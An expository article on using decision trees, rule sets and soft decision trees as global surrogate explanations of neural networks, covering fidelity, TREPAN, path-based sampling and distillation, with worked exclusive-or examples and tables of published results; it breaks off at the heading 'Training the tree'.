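# Decision trees, decision sets and recursive partitioning as global explanations of neural networks

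## What it means to explain a whole network with a simpler model

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers describing a case, called features, and returns an output such as a class, a probability or a price. The features might be a patient's age and blood pressure, or the pixels of a photograph. Engineers train the network by adjusting a large set of internal numbers, the weights, until its outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network is often accurate but nearly always hard to read. One old response is to fit a second model to the network, small enough for a person to read in full, and treat it as a description of the network. If the second model covers every input the network might receive, it is a global surrogate. Global surrogates are usually decision trees, sets of if-then rules, or maps that divide the inputs into regions.

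In a sense, a neural network's weights contain everything there is to know about the function it computes. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, and the next layer does the same with the results. But a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* says a person has no chance of following the exact path from input to output at that scale. A weight also means nothing by itself, since its effect depends on all the units before and after it. Two networks with different weights can even compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output the same. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called it an inherent defect of neural networks that the learned knowledge is hidden in a large number of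 connections.

The definitions are easier to follow with a network small enough to check by hand. This one takes two features, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and every point (x1, x2) in the unit square is equally likely. The network outputs "yes" when exactly one feature exceeds 0.5 and "no" otherwise, a function called exclusive-or. The point (0.8, 0.3) gets a "yes", while (0.8, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.3) both get a "no". Knowing only one feature does not help predict the output. Among the points with x1 = 0.8, for example, half get a "yes".

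### Surrogates and fidelity

Fitting a surrogate is ordinary training with one substitution. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about explanations, builds a global surrogate by training a decision tree on the labels that the network predicts, in place of the true ones. The rest of the procedure stays as it was. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), Vidal and Ferry write the general problem as

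$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, h) + \lambda R(g)$$

where h is the network, g is a candidate from some readable family of models, L measures how far g departs from h, and R charges for complexity, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of rules. The constant λ sets how much disagreement a person will accept for a shorter model. Note that R counts size, which is only a stand-in for readability. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found this stand-in all over the literature, and found no work with real experiments on how long people need to understand an explanation.

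Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the share on which a model gives the true output. With y for the true label,

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \Pr[g(x) = h(x)], \qquad \text{accuracy}(g) = \Pr[g(x) = y].$$

When the output is a number rather than a class, a common measure of fidelity is R², the share of the variance in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Fidelity can depend heavily on the query distribution, which is the distribution of inputs used to query the network. For example, a surrogate for the exclusive-or network that answers "yes" whenever x1 exceeds 0.5 has 50% fidelity over the whole square, but 100% if all the queries come from the bottom half, where x2 is at most 0.5.

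Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, tested a surrogate tree on simulated data in which four features determined the label and eight were noise. He trained a gradient boosting machine (an ensemble of many trees, about as opaque as a network) on the data and fitted a single tree to its outputs. The four real features stood out in the tree. This is encouraging, but with real data nobody knows beforehand which features matter. Hall cautions that there are few theoretical guarantees that a surrogate tree truly represents the model behind it, and he advises always reporting a measure of the tree's error.

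### Growing a decision tree

A decision tree sends an input through a sequence of tests to a leaf, which holds the output. The most common kind of tree compares one feature with a threshold at each test. This is called an axis-aligned split because its boundary runs parallel to an axis when the features are plotted. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, so its boundary is slanted.

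The algorithm that grows the tree chooses its tests one at a time, by a score for how mixed the answers are on either side of the cut. A standard score is Gini impurity. For a group in which a fraction p of the answers are "yes", it equals

$$1 - p^2 - (1-p)^2,$$

which is 0 when all the answers agree and 0.5, its maximum, when they divide evenly.

Suppose a network classifies five of ten loan applications as "yes" and five as "no". The impurity of the ten is 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. Splitting them by the test "income above 30,000" might put four "yes" and one "no" in the group that passes, and one "yes" and four "no" in the group that fails. Each group has an impurity of 1 − 0.64 − 0.04 = 0.32, so their weighted average is also 0.32, down from 0.5 before the split.

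The algorithm makes this calculation for every feature and candidate threshold, keeps the test with the largest drop, and then repeats the process inside each of the two groups, which is called recursive partitioning. It stops when a group is pure or too small to divide, or when the tree reaches a depth the user has set. Each leaf then takes the majority answer of its group. A tree that stopped after the income test would agree with the network on eight of the ten applications.

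The method is greedy, in that it takes the best split available now and never looks ahead. Vidal and Ferry call its decisions myopic, and cite several studies that gained a few percentage points of accuracy by optimising the whole tree at once. Exclusive-or is about as bad a case as one could design. Cut the square at any threshold on either feature, and each side still holds "yes" and "no" in equal parts. The impurity stays at 0.5, so no first split looks better than any other, and on a finite sample of queries the luck of the draw settles where the first cut goes. Yet a tree with two levels of tests reproduces the network perfectly:

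```
if x1 > 0.5:
    if x2 > 0.5:  no
    else:         yes
else:
    if x2 > 0.5:  yes
    else:         no
```

Every path from the top of a tree to a leaf amounts to an if-then rule, with the tests along the path as its conditions. Written out, the four paths make a decision set, an unordered collection of rules that a person can read one by one:

- If x1 > 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, then no.
- If x1 > 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, then yes.
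- If x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 > 0.5, then yes.
- If x1 ≤ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0.5, then no.

Each rule fixes a range for both features, so each also marks out a rectangle, and the four rectangles tile the square:

| | x1 ≤ 0.5 | x1 > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **x2 > 0.5** | yes | no |
| **x2 ≤ 0.5** | no | yes |

Converting a tree to rules or regions is therefore mechanical, but converting a decision set to a tree is not, because the set need not have come from a tree. As Guidotti and colleagues point out, exactly one leaf of a tree applies to any input, while an input can satisfy two rules that give different outputs, and the decision set then needs a further procedure to choose between them. (A rule list avoids this by ranking the rules and applying the first that fits, but then a reader needs the first four rules to interpret the fifth.) Rules can be shorter than a tree, though. If "no" is the default, the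 two "yes" rules above are enough, while the tree still needs its four leaves.

### Explanations of one prediction

A local explanation accounts for one prediction and holds for one input or inputs close to it. Many local explanations are attributions, which give each feature a number for its contribution to that prediction. Two attribution methods come up often in arguments about surrogates.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and records the network's output on each. It then fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the attribution.

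Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a network, a feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that this is the only attribution that adds up feature by feature and satisfies three conditions they considered desirable. One condition is that the contributions and a base value sum exactly to the model's output.

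If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the exclusive-or network's expected output at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.5 when at most one feature is known and 1 when both are. The feature revealed second gets the whole rise of 0.5, so each feature averages 0.25 over the two orders.

LIME also fits a surrogate, but only to a small region of the input space, and the fit can be poor. Hall applied it to three predictions of his boosting machine and got local R² values of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.40. For the prediction with an R² of 0.40, LIME gave the largest attribution to a noise feature.

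Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a feature can matter a great deal overall but hardly at all near a given input, or the reverse, so a faithful local explanation need not be faithful elsewhere. They added that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, which is true if the global fidelity is perfect. But a surrogate that agrees with the network on 95% of inputs can still be wrong about every input in some small region. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) likewise warns that a global surrogate may smooth away distinct regimes in the model's behaviour.

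### Describing the network, replacing it, learning about the data

People who fit a surrogate to a network may want to know what the network does, including its mistakes. They may instead want an accurate, readable model to replace it. Or they may want to learn about the subject of the data, such as patients or house prices, and use the network to find patterns there. The fitting procedure can be the same for all three aims, which is probably why researchers so often confuse them.

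Zhou distinguished describing a network from replacing it. The prevailing framework of the time graded extracted rules on both fidelity and accuracy. He argued that these criteria conflict when the network gets a test case wrong, because rules that copy the mistake lose accuracy and rules that correct it lose fidelity. Rules with 100% fidelity have exactly the network's accuracy. Zhou therefore wanted to drop accuracy as a criterion when the goal is to understand the network, and to drop fidelity when the goal is a good readable model. Several researchers had reported that their extracted rules generalised better than the network they came from. This is good news for someone who wants to replace the network, but it is a defect in a description, because rules that outperform the network cannot be an account of how it works.

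If a simpler model is meant to replace the network, one can also ask why the network is needed at all, since a readable model could be fitted directly to the original data. Guidotti and colleagues treat direct fitting as a separate problem, which they call transparent box design. Zhou's answer was that training a network first makes sense only when the network is more accurate than the alternatives.

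A surrogate's fidelity to a network does not justify using the surrogate to draw conclusions about the data. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the network reached an R² of 0.87 on the true costs, compared with 0.78 for a linear model trained directly on the data. The linear surrogate matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92, but its R² on the true costs was only 0.67, lower than that of the linear model trained on the data.

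The size of that shortfall is a bit odd. Both linear models use the same features. If both were exact least-squares fits on one large sample, the figures would imply that most of the network's remaining error was linear in those features, and a network that good should have learned that linear part. Eshbaugh gives no error bars for this dataset, so the 0.67 deserves some caution, but the distinction does not depend on it. On Californian house prices, the surrogate's fidelity was about the same, near 0.65, for districts in the middle of the income range and for the richest tenth, which were excluded from training. The surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle range and better than the network among the richest. Fidelity did not reflect this difference because it is calculated without the true prices.

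Even an accurate surrogate may not show how the world works. According to *Methods Overview*, reading a model as a statement about the world requires assuming that the model's structure reflects the world's, but several models with different structures often predict about equally well.

### The positions

Most work fits a simpler model to the network's outputs and accepts some disagreement between the two to keep the model short. The classic example is TREPAN, an algorithm from the 1990s that grows a tree by querying the network for its outputs. A later example is soft decision trees, whose tests give probabilities of going left or right.

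Other approaches start from explanations of single predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that explaining a complex model in a way that is both globally faithful and readable was an unsolved problem, and proposed instead to show users a few representative predictions, each with its local explanation.

An exact conversion must produce a model that agrees with the network on every input. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) derives a list of rules with this property from the network's parameters. If such a conversion succeeds, the result is completely faithful to the network, but people may still be unable to read it.

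Some people would not use surrogates at all for important decisions. Vidal and Ferry trace this view to Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that an approximate surrogate adds its own opacity and possible error, and that people should prefer models that are readable from the start whenever possible. Vidal and Ferry reply that in many situations a more complex model predicts better and still needs to be explained.

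## Growing a decision tree from the network's answers

Each test in a decision tree divides the examples that reach it, so a tree grown on a fixed dataset soon has few examples left for each new test. The Cleveland heart-disease data covers 303 patients. A tree with five full levels of tests has 32 leaves, or nine to ten patients per leaf on average, and the algorithm chooses each of the lowest tests from about nineteen patients. Tests chosen from so few examples tend to fit chance patterns in the sample. Frosst and Hinton (2017) state in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that the lower parts of a tree overfit unless the training set is exponentially large compared with the tree's depth.

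A trained network removes this limit. It returns an output for any input, so someone fitting a surrogate can make up new patients, run the network on them and use the outputs as labels. Labeling this way takes very little computation, and the labels contain no noise because the same input always produces the same output. Whoever fits the surrogate can also generate more inputs wherever the tree has too little data. If the network has learned the task better than a tree could from the original examples, the surrogate may gain part of that advantage.

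### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm based on this argument. Many earlier methods for extracting rules needed a network with a special architecture, or assumed that each hidden unit was close to fully on or fully off. TREPAN only runs the network on inputs and records the outputs, so it works on any classifier.

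TREPAN first runs the network on the training examples and replaces their labels with the network's outputs. The tree starts as a single leaf. TREPAN then repeatedly takes a leaf, gathers inputs that reach it, picks a test that separates the network's answers, and replaces the leaf with that test, adding a new leaf for each outcome.

If fewer than a set number of training examples reach a leaf (1,000 in the paper's experiments), TREPAN generates the rest and queries the network for their labels. The generated inputs must satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to the leaf. For a leaf that holds patients over 50 with high cholesterol, every generated patient must be over 50 and have high cholesterol. Within these constraints, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random from that feature's distribution in the training data. TREPAN therefore uses as many inputs to choose a test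 at the bottom of the tree as it does at the top.

Drawing each feature independently ignores correlations between features, so a made-up patient may be 25 years old with the arteries of a 70-year-old. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), describes a later version of TREPAN that partly fixes this. It re-estimates the feature distributions from the training examples that reach a node, and uses the new estimates if a statistical test shows that they differ from those higher in the tree.

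TREPAN uses an unusual kind of test, the m-of-n test, which lists n conditions and passes an input that satisfies at least m of them. For example, "at least 2 of (smoker, over 50, high cholesterol)" is a single test. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs five tests to do the same. To build an m-of-n test, TREPAN starts from the best single condition and keeps adding conditions, with or without raising m, as long as the score improves.

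An m-of-n test makes it harder to draw queries further down the tree, because an input can pass it in several ways. Craven's procedure picks conditions at random, in proportion to how likely each is to hold, and forces enough of them to hold. In his own worked example, the resulting queries don't quite follow the joint distribution of the features given the constraints, although he states that they do. There, x1 is uniform between 0.4 and 1, x2 is true half the time, and a query must satisfy at least one of "x1 < 0.6" and "x2 is true". Both conditions hold for a quarter of all inputs that pass the test, but for two fifths of the queries that the procedure draws. The effect on the finished tree is probably small.

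Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start on the next. TREPAN grows the tree wherever it stands to gain the most fidelity, and scores each leaf N by

$$f(N) = \text{reach}(N) \times \big(1 - \text{fidelity}(N)\big),$$

where reach(N) is the share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A leaf that 40% of inputs reach, with 90% agreement, scores 0.04. A leaf that only 10% reach, with 50% agreement, scores 0.05 and goes first. One can thus stop at any size and have a tree that used its tests roughly where they mattered most.

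TREPAN stops expanding a leaf when nearly every input there gets the same answer. Since it can only sample, it draws queries until either a dissenting answer turns up or it has seen

$$n = \frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

unanimous ones, where ε is the share of dissenters it will tolerate and z depends on the accepted risk of error. With both the tolerance and the risk at 5%, as in the 1990s paper, 52 unanimous answers are enough. The user also sets a limit on the whole tree, which was 15 tests in those experiments.

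### How well TREPAN's trees matched

Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four datasets, with C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns a tree directly from the data, for comparison. All figures are percentages on test examples:

| | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (a DNA task) | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
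| Protein coding (also DNA) | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional voting | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The trees grown from the network's answers outperformed those grown from the raw data on all four problems, and the difference was statistically significant on all but the promoter problem. TREPAN's trees were also small. On the protein-coding data, TREPAN used 10 tests compared with C4.5's 155, although TREPAN's tests contained 36 conditions in total. This is good evidence that growing a tree from a network's answers can work better than growing it from the raw data.

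High values in the fidelity column can mislead, because two classifiers that are both usually right will usually agree, even if they are unrelated. On the protein-coding data, the network and the C4.5 tree would agree on about 86% of cases if they made their mistakes independently. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same hard cases, so the true figure is probably higher, which makes TREPAN's 92.4% less impressive. The same calculation gives only about 64% on the heart data, so TREPAN's 94.1% there is much stronger evidence that its tree follows the network. Craven and Shavlik report fidelity only for TREPAN's trees, so the C4.5 trees' agreement with the networks can only be estimated. Oddly, the promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network it was supposed to describe.

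Craven's thesis adds harder cases, using at least 10,000 inputs to choose each test and growing trees of up to 31 tests. For diagnosing faults in telephone lines, the model was an ensemble of twenty networks with nearly 11,000 weights on average. Trees of nine or ten tests agreed with the ensemble 89.3% of the time.

Queries helped much less with a network that other researchers had trained to predict the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. With only its first test, the tree reached almost 80% fidelity on whether the rate would rise or fall, and further tests barely changed that. Craven's explanation is that the network's predictions clustered around zero, so "up" and "down" alternated many times across the input space. A small tree could not represent that pattern, even with plenty of data. The tree did capture the large predicted moves, and trading on its predictions earned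 nearly the same profit as trading on the network's.

Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019) write in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* that fitting a tree to a trained network mostly gives unsatisfactory accuracy and fidelity. They add a penalty during the network's training so that small trees can approximate the function it learns. This makes their method less general than TREPAN, because it can't be used to explain a network that has already been trained.

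*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) reports that TREPAN's m-of-n tests also became cumbersome on problems with many features, and several successors went back to ordinary tests. One kept TREPAN's sampling method but grew the tree with CART, a standard tree algorithm like C4.5.

### Sampling along the path

In 1996 Breiman and Shang proposed "born-again trees", which, like TREPAN, learn from new inputs labelled by the original model. Their method uses rejection sampling to get inputs for a deep node, drawing from the whole input space and discarding any that do not reach the node. If one input in a thousand reaches it, each usable example takes about a thousand draws. Deep nodes are therefore short of examples again, which is the problem the queries were meant to solve.

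Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, avoid the waste by drawing only inputs that reach the node. They first fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training data, which describes the data as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. The features are independent within each cluster, but the clusters have different centres, so the mixture captures some of the relations between features that TREPAN's basic sampling misses.

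Their tree uses axis-aligned splits, so the path to a node confines each feature i to a range from s_i to t_i (either end may be infinite). If cluster j has weight φ_j overall, its weight among the inputs that reach the node is proportional to

$$\phi_j \prod_i P_{ji},$$

where P_ji is the share of cluster j's bell curve for feature i that lies inside the range. To calculate it, measure the two ends of the range in standard deviations from the cluster's mean, look up the standard normal's cumulative probability at each end, and subtract. The algorithm picks a cluster using the new weights and then draws each feature from that cluster's bell curve, cut off at the ends of the range.

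For example, suppose patients form two equally common clusters with mean ages of 30 and 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. The test "age over 50" is passed by 2.3% of the younger cluster and 84.1% of the older one, so the new weights below that test are about 0.03 and 0.97. Every draw is over 50, so none has to be discarded, and none is discarded at deeper nodes either.

With the samples in hand, Bastani and colleagues choose splits by Gini impurity, weighted by how many inputs are affected. If H(N) is the impurity of node N multiplied by the probability of reaching it, the gain from a split is

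$$G = H(N) - H(N_{\text{left}}) - H(N_{\text{right}}).$$

The algorithm finds the best split for each leaf, makes the split with the largest gain, and repeats until the tree reaches a preset size or the largest gain is zero.

The method had higher fidelity than CART on all twelve combinations of dataset and model, five of which used neural networks. For the three neural networks that did classification, fidelity is an F1 score from 0 to 1, which combines the share of the network's "yes" cases that the tree finds with the share of the tree's "yes" cases that match the network's. For the two with numerical outputs, it is the mean squared difference between the tree's outputs and the network's, where lower is better.

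| Task for the neural network | Measure | Bastani and colleagues | CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatology | F1 | 0.997 | 0.964 |
| Breast cancer | F1 | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Prostate cancer | F1 | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Car fuel economy | squared difference | 2.37 | 2.59 |
| Student grades | squared difference | 4.27 | 5.10 |

The direction is consistent, but most of the margins are small and the table has no error bars. The prostate data covers only 97 patients, so a gap of 0.022 there is weak evidence on its own. On the student grades, the tree beat CART but still didn't describe the network well. Its squared difference from the network was nearly two thirds of the network's own mean squared error on the true grades, which was 6.60. A random forest (an ensemble of trees) trained on the same grades was far easier to imitate, with a squared difference of 0.40.

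Bastani and colleagues also compared their trees with rule lists and decision sets, using two models that were not neural networks. One was a random forest that predicted diabetes risk from 384 features. The other was a controller for the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The trees had much higher fidelity than both alternatives, and the program for decision sets could not handle the diabetes data. Part of the trees' advantage may come from how the data were prepared. The two rule-based programs needed numerical features sorted into bins, which turned the cart-pole's 4 features into 28, and Bastani and colleagues suspect that this caused overfitting.

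To measure stability, they extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and counted how often two trees tested the same feature against the same threshold at the same position. With 2,000 samples per node, the share was 0.52, compared with 0.22 for born-again trees. With 20,000, it was 0.67, compared with 0.25. Sampling along the path helps, since ten times the data barely raised the share for born-again trees. Even with 20,000 samples, a third of the tests differed between runs on the same forest, which is a general problem with trees.

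### Whether people could read the trees

In the same paper, 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning answered questions about the extracted models. For the diabetes forest, each student saw a 31-node tree and a rule list. Some questions were about how the model would classify a certain patient, and others were about which patients a feature mattered for, such as which group of smokers a hospital should persuade to quit.

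The students answered more accurately with the tree than with the rule list (p = 0.02), although the tree was much larger. They had trouble with the order of the rules in the list. One question required them to see that only the first three rules applied to patients taking arthritis medication, and 65% got it right, while 91% correctly answered the matching question about the tree. For the cart-pole controller, the tree was compared with a decision set, and the difference was not significant.

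A reader can understand a surrogate correctly and still be wrong about the model it approximates. Bastani and colleagues therefore checked, for four of the five diabetes questions, whether the right answer according to the surrogate was also right for the forest. The tree's answer was right for all four questions and the rule list's for three. This is reassuring, but the check covered only four questions, and the readers were trained in machine learning. The study does not show that doctors would do as well, or that the result carries over to neural networks.

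The best example of the method's usefulness is a pattern in the diabetes tree that Bastani and colleagues discussed with a physician. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree assigned low risk to those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. The physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor recently, who may have told them how to lower their risk. Bastani and colleagues confirmed that the pattern was present in the forest and in the data. None of the features involved were among the forest's 40 most influential, so a ranking of features would not have revealed it. Someone who used the forest to decide on preventive care would have withdrawn it from people who needed it.

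### What more samples cannot fix

Bastani and colleagues compare the tree their algorithm extracts with T*, the tree it would grow with unlimited samples. They prove that for any ε and δ above zero, there is a number of samples per node with which the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem does not guarantee that T* agrees with the network. T* is still a greedy tree of limited size, so its fidelity to the network may be low.

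For example, with unlimited samples spread evenly over the square, every possible first split for the exclusive-or network from the previous section has a gain of zero. The algorithm stops when the gain is zero, so T* is a single leaf that gives the same answer for every input. Its fidelity is 50%, although a tree with four leaves would match the network exactly.

The algorithm does better with a finite sample. By chance, some cut will seem to have a small gain, say x1 at 0.3. Splitting x2 at 0.5 then has a real gain on both sides of that cut, and two more splits of x1 at 0.5 complete a nearly perfect tree with six leaves. The position of the first cut varies from run to run.

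Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover this network, because it assumes that the best split is always unique. Bastani and colleagues reasonably call exact ties very unlikely in practice, but near-ties can still be a problem. If two features matter only, or almost only, in combination, the first split on either has a tiny gain, and a greedy algorithm limited to a few leaves may well use them on other splits.

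TREPAN partly avoids this problem. It ranks leaves by disagreement with the network, so a leaf with 50% fidelity goes to the front of the queue even if no single split helps. Its m-of-n tests can also combine two features. The test "at least 2 of: x1 > 0.5, x2 > 0.5" passes only the top right quarter of the square, where every answer is "no". Two thirds of the answers in the rest of the square are "yes". This split lowers the average impurity from 0.5 to 0.33, and two ordinary tests then complete an exact tree. Craven reported that stopping early caused TREPAN no trouble in his experiments, and offered the m-of-n tests as one explanation.

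The theorem also does not specify how many samples are enough. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) addresses this with TREPAC, an algorithm that uses probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that relates sample size to error, to estimate how much data and how many tests a tree needs. TREPAC then has the model label a training set of that size and grows the tree until the tree reaches a size limit, has nothing left to expand, or makes few enough mistakes on that set.

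### Where the queries come from

The exclusive-or example depends on the queries being spread evenly. Suppose 55% of them fall in the top half of the square, where x2 exceeds 0.5. Splitting x1 at 0.5 then lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.495. The gain is small but not zero, so with unlimited samples the algorithm makes the split, and a test on x2 on each side completes an exact tree. This slight shift in the queries raises the ideal tree's fidelity from 50% to 100%, with the same network and algorithm.

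The query distribution matters mainly because a small tree cannot match a complicated network everywhere, so it will match where the queries are. Craven considered uniform queries reasonable for someone who wants the same fidelity over the whole input space. He preferred queries that resemble the data, because a short tree should be most faithful where examples are likely to occur.

Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, show how poorly a tree can match a network when nobody knows what the real data looks like, for instance because it is confidential. One of their networks predicted whether credit-card customers in Taiwan would default. They fitted a tree to its answers on 10,000 made-up customers. The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on these customers but only 25.3% on real ones, where random guessing would give about 50%.

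The tree first split customers by whether a past monthly payment had been above 373,000, and every leaf for customers with such a payment predicted no default. Only 6 of the 30,000 real customers had paid that much. Of the rest, 29,928 ended up in a single leaf that predicted default, although about 78% of customers do not default. The tree described the network's behaviour decently on artificial customers, with 82.7% fidelity, and that is the only fidelity anyone could have calculated without the real data.

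Marton and colleagues repeated the exercise on eight datasets with three ways of making up inputs: uniform between 0 and 1, standard normal, and a mixture that picks a random type of distribution for each feature. Some of the average fidelities, in percent, were:

| | Mixture | Uniform | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (Wisconsin, original) | 83.6 | 39.4 | 31.9 |
| Heart disease | 74.7 | 85.7 | 80.3 |
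| House loans | 77.0 | 96.9 | 59.8 |
| Credit-card default | 69.2 | 74.8 | 34.3 |
| Mean of all eight | 73.2 | 72.8 | 59.7 |

No sampling method is best on every dataset, and the gap between the best and worst methods on a single dataset can exceed 50 points. Using more than 10,000 samples did not raise fidelity. This limits the argument for unlimited queries, because querying the network on more samples doesn't help if the samples are poorly chosen.

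Marton and colleagues had a reason to look for such failures, because they were promoting a rival method in which a second network produces the tree directly from the first network's weights. That method averaged 86.2% on the same datasets. Their comparison is also weak evidence against TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues, because both start from the training data. In a two-dimensional example by Marton and colleagues, an ordinary tree fitted with access to the training data matched the network closely.

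Having the training data does not settle the matter, however, because the network may later be used on different inputs. Bastani and colleagues had records from two healthcare providers. At one, 2% of patients had a diagnosis of "mixed hyperlipidemia" (a form of high cholesterol), and at the other 19% did, apparently because doctors recorded the same condition under different codes. A tree fitted to queries that resemble the first provider's patients is unlikely to test for that code, and its fidelity on those patients does not indicate its fidelity on the second provider's. A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without the distribution on which it was measured. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the distribution of queries part of the definition of an interpretability task, alongside the class of permitted explanations and the measure of error. Unlike the queries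 discussed here, its queries can include interventions on the network's internal parts.

### Imitating a controller

When a network is used as a controller, the distribution of states to query depends on whether the network or the tree is in control. Craven applied TREPAN to a network that ran four simulated elevators in a ten-storey building, deciding whether a car should stop at the next floor or go on. He recorded 16,623 of the network's decisions over 30 simulated hours and extracted a tree with only four tests, which agreed with the network in about 90% of states, even under traffic patterns that he had not used to grow it. But the network was controlling the elevators when he collected those states. If the tree were in control, one wrong decision would leave a car on a floor where the network would not have left it, and the next decision would have to start from there. A tree that errs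 independently in 10% of decisions has only a 35% chance of matching the network ten times in a row, and after the first error it is in situations that its training sample may not contain, where its error rate could be much higher. The solution is to let the tree control the elevators, record the states it reaches, run the network on those states to get its decisions, and refit the tree with the new examples added, repeating as necessary. Someone who only wants to describe the network's decisions while the network stays in control can skip this and sample from the states that the network encounters.

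## Soft decision trees trained on a network's probabilities

TREPAN and the method of Bastani and colleagues use only the network's final answer for each input. The last layer of a classification network gives a probability for every class, and the final answer is the most probable class. A tree grown from final answers therefore treats an image classified as a 3 with 99% probability the same as one classified as a 3 with 55% probability.

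Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, trace the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave it its usual form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The teacher computes a score z_k for each class k, and the following formula turns the scores into probabilities:

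$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature T is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together, which gives the unlikely classes more influence on the student. Suppose a network that classifies only three digits gives an image a score of 6 for "3", 4 for "8" and 1 for "5". At T = 1 the probabilities are 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%, and at T = 4 they are 53%, 32% and 15%. A label would contain only the "3", while the probabilities also show that, according to the network, the image is closer to an 8 than to a 5.

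Most distillation also uses the true labels. Suh and Jha write the quantity that the student minimises as

$$L = \alpha T^2\, \mathrm{KL}(p^{t} \,\|\, p^{s}) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathrm{CE}(s, y).$$

The first term measures how far the student's probabilities p^s are from the teacher's, p^t, both at temperature T. The second penalises the student for giving the true class y a low probability, and α sets the balance between the two. The factor T² compensates for the gradients of the first term, which shrink as 1/T². Hinton and his co-authors found that giving the true labels a small weight helps, since a student usually can't match the teacher exactly and does better if it errs towards the right answer. Zhou's conflict between fidelity and accuracy arises here too. The second term makes sense if the goal is accuracy, but it pulls the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong,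 which is a drawback if the student is meant to describe the teacher.

Distillation doesn't guarantee that a student will agree closely with its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports students whose predictions differed a lot from their teachers', although the students had the capacity to match them perfectly. When the teacher and student were networks of the same design, adding generated images to the training set raised their agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. In the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), students that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, but agreement always stayed below 100%.

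### The tree of Frosst and Hinton

The student in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* is a tree that gradient descent can train. An ordinary tree is unsuitable for this, because a tiny change to a threshold either leaves an input's output as it was or switches it abruptly, so there is no slope to follow. Frosst and Hinton therefore made each test probabilistic. Every inner node i has a filter w_i, which holds one weight per feature, and a bias b_i. An input x goes right with probability

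$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is an oblique split with a blurred boundary. On the boundary, the weighted sum is 0 and the input is equally likely to go left or right. The inverse temperature β sets how fast the probability changes on either side. If the sum is 0.5, the probability of going right is 62% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 10. Frosst and Hinton added β to avoid very soft decisions.

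The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. Training sets each leaf's probability distribution over the classes. The distribution is then fixed, so every input that reaches the leaf gets the same one, which is why Frosst and Hinton call the leaves "bigots".

The exclusive-or function from the first section makes a small example. Let the root compute x1 − 0.5 and let both nodes below it compute x2 − 0.5, with β = 10. The point (0.8, 0.3) then goes right at the root with probability 0.953 and right at the next node with probability 0.119, which gives four path probabilities:

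| Path | Probability | Leaf |
|---|---|---|
| right, then left | 0.839 | yes |
| right, then right | 0.114 | no |
| left, then left | 0.042 | no |
| left, then right | 0.006 | yes |

### Training the tree

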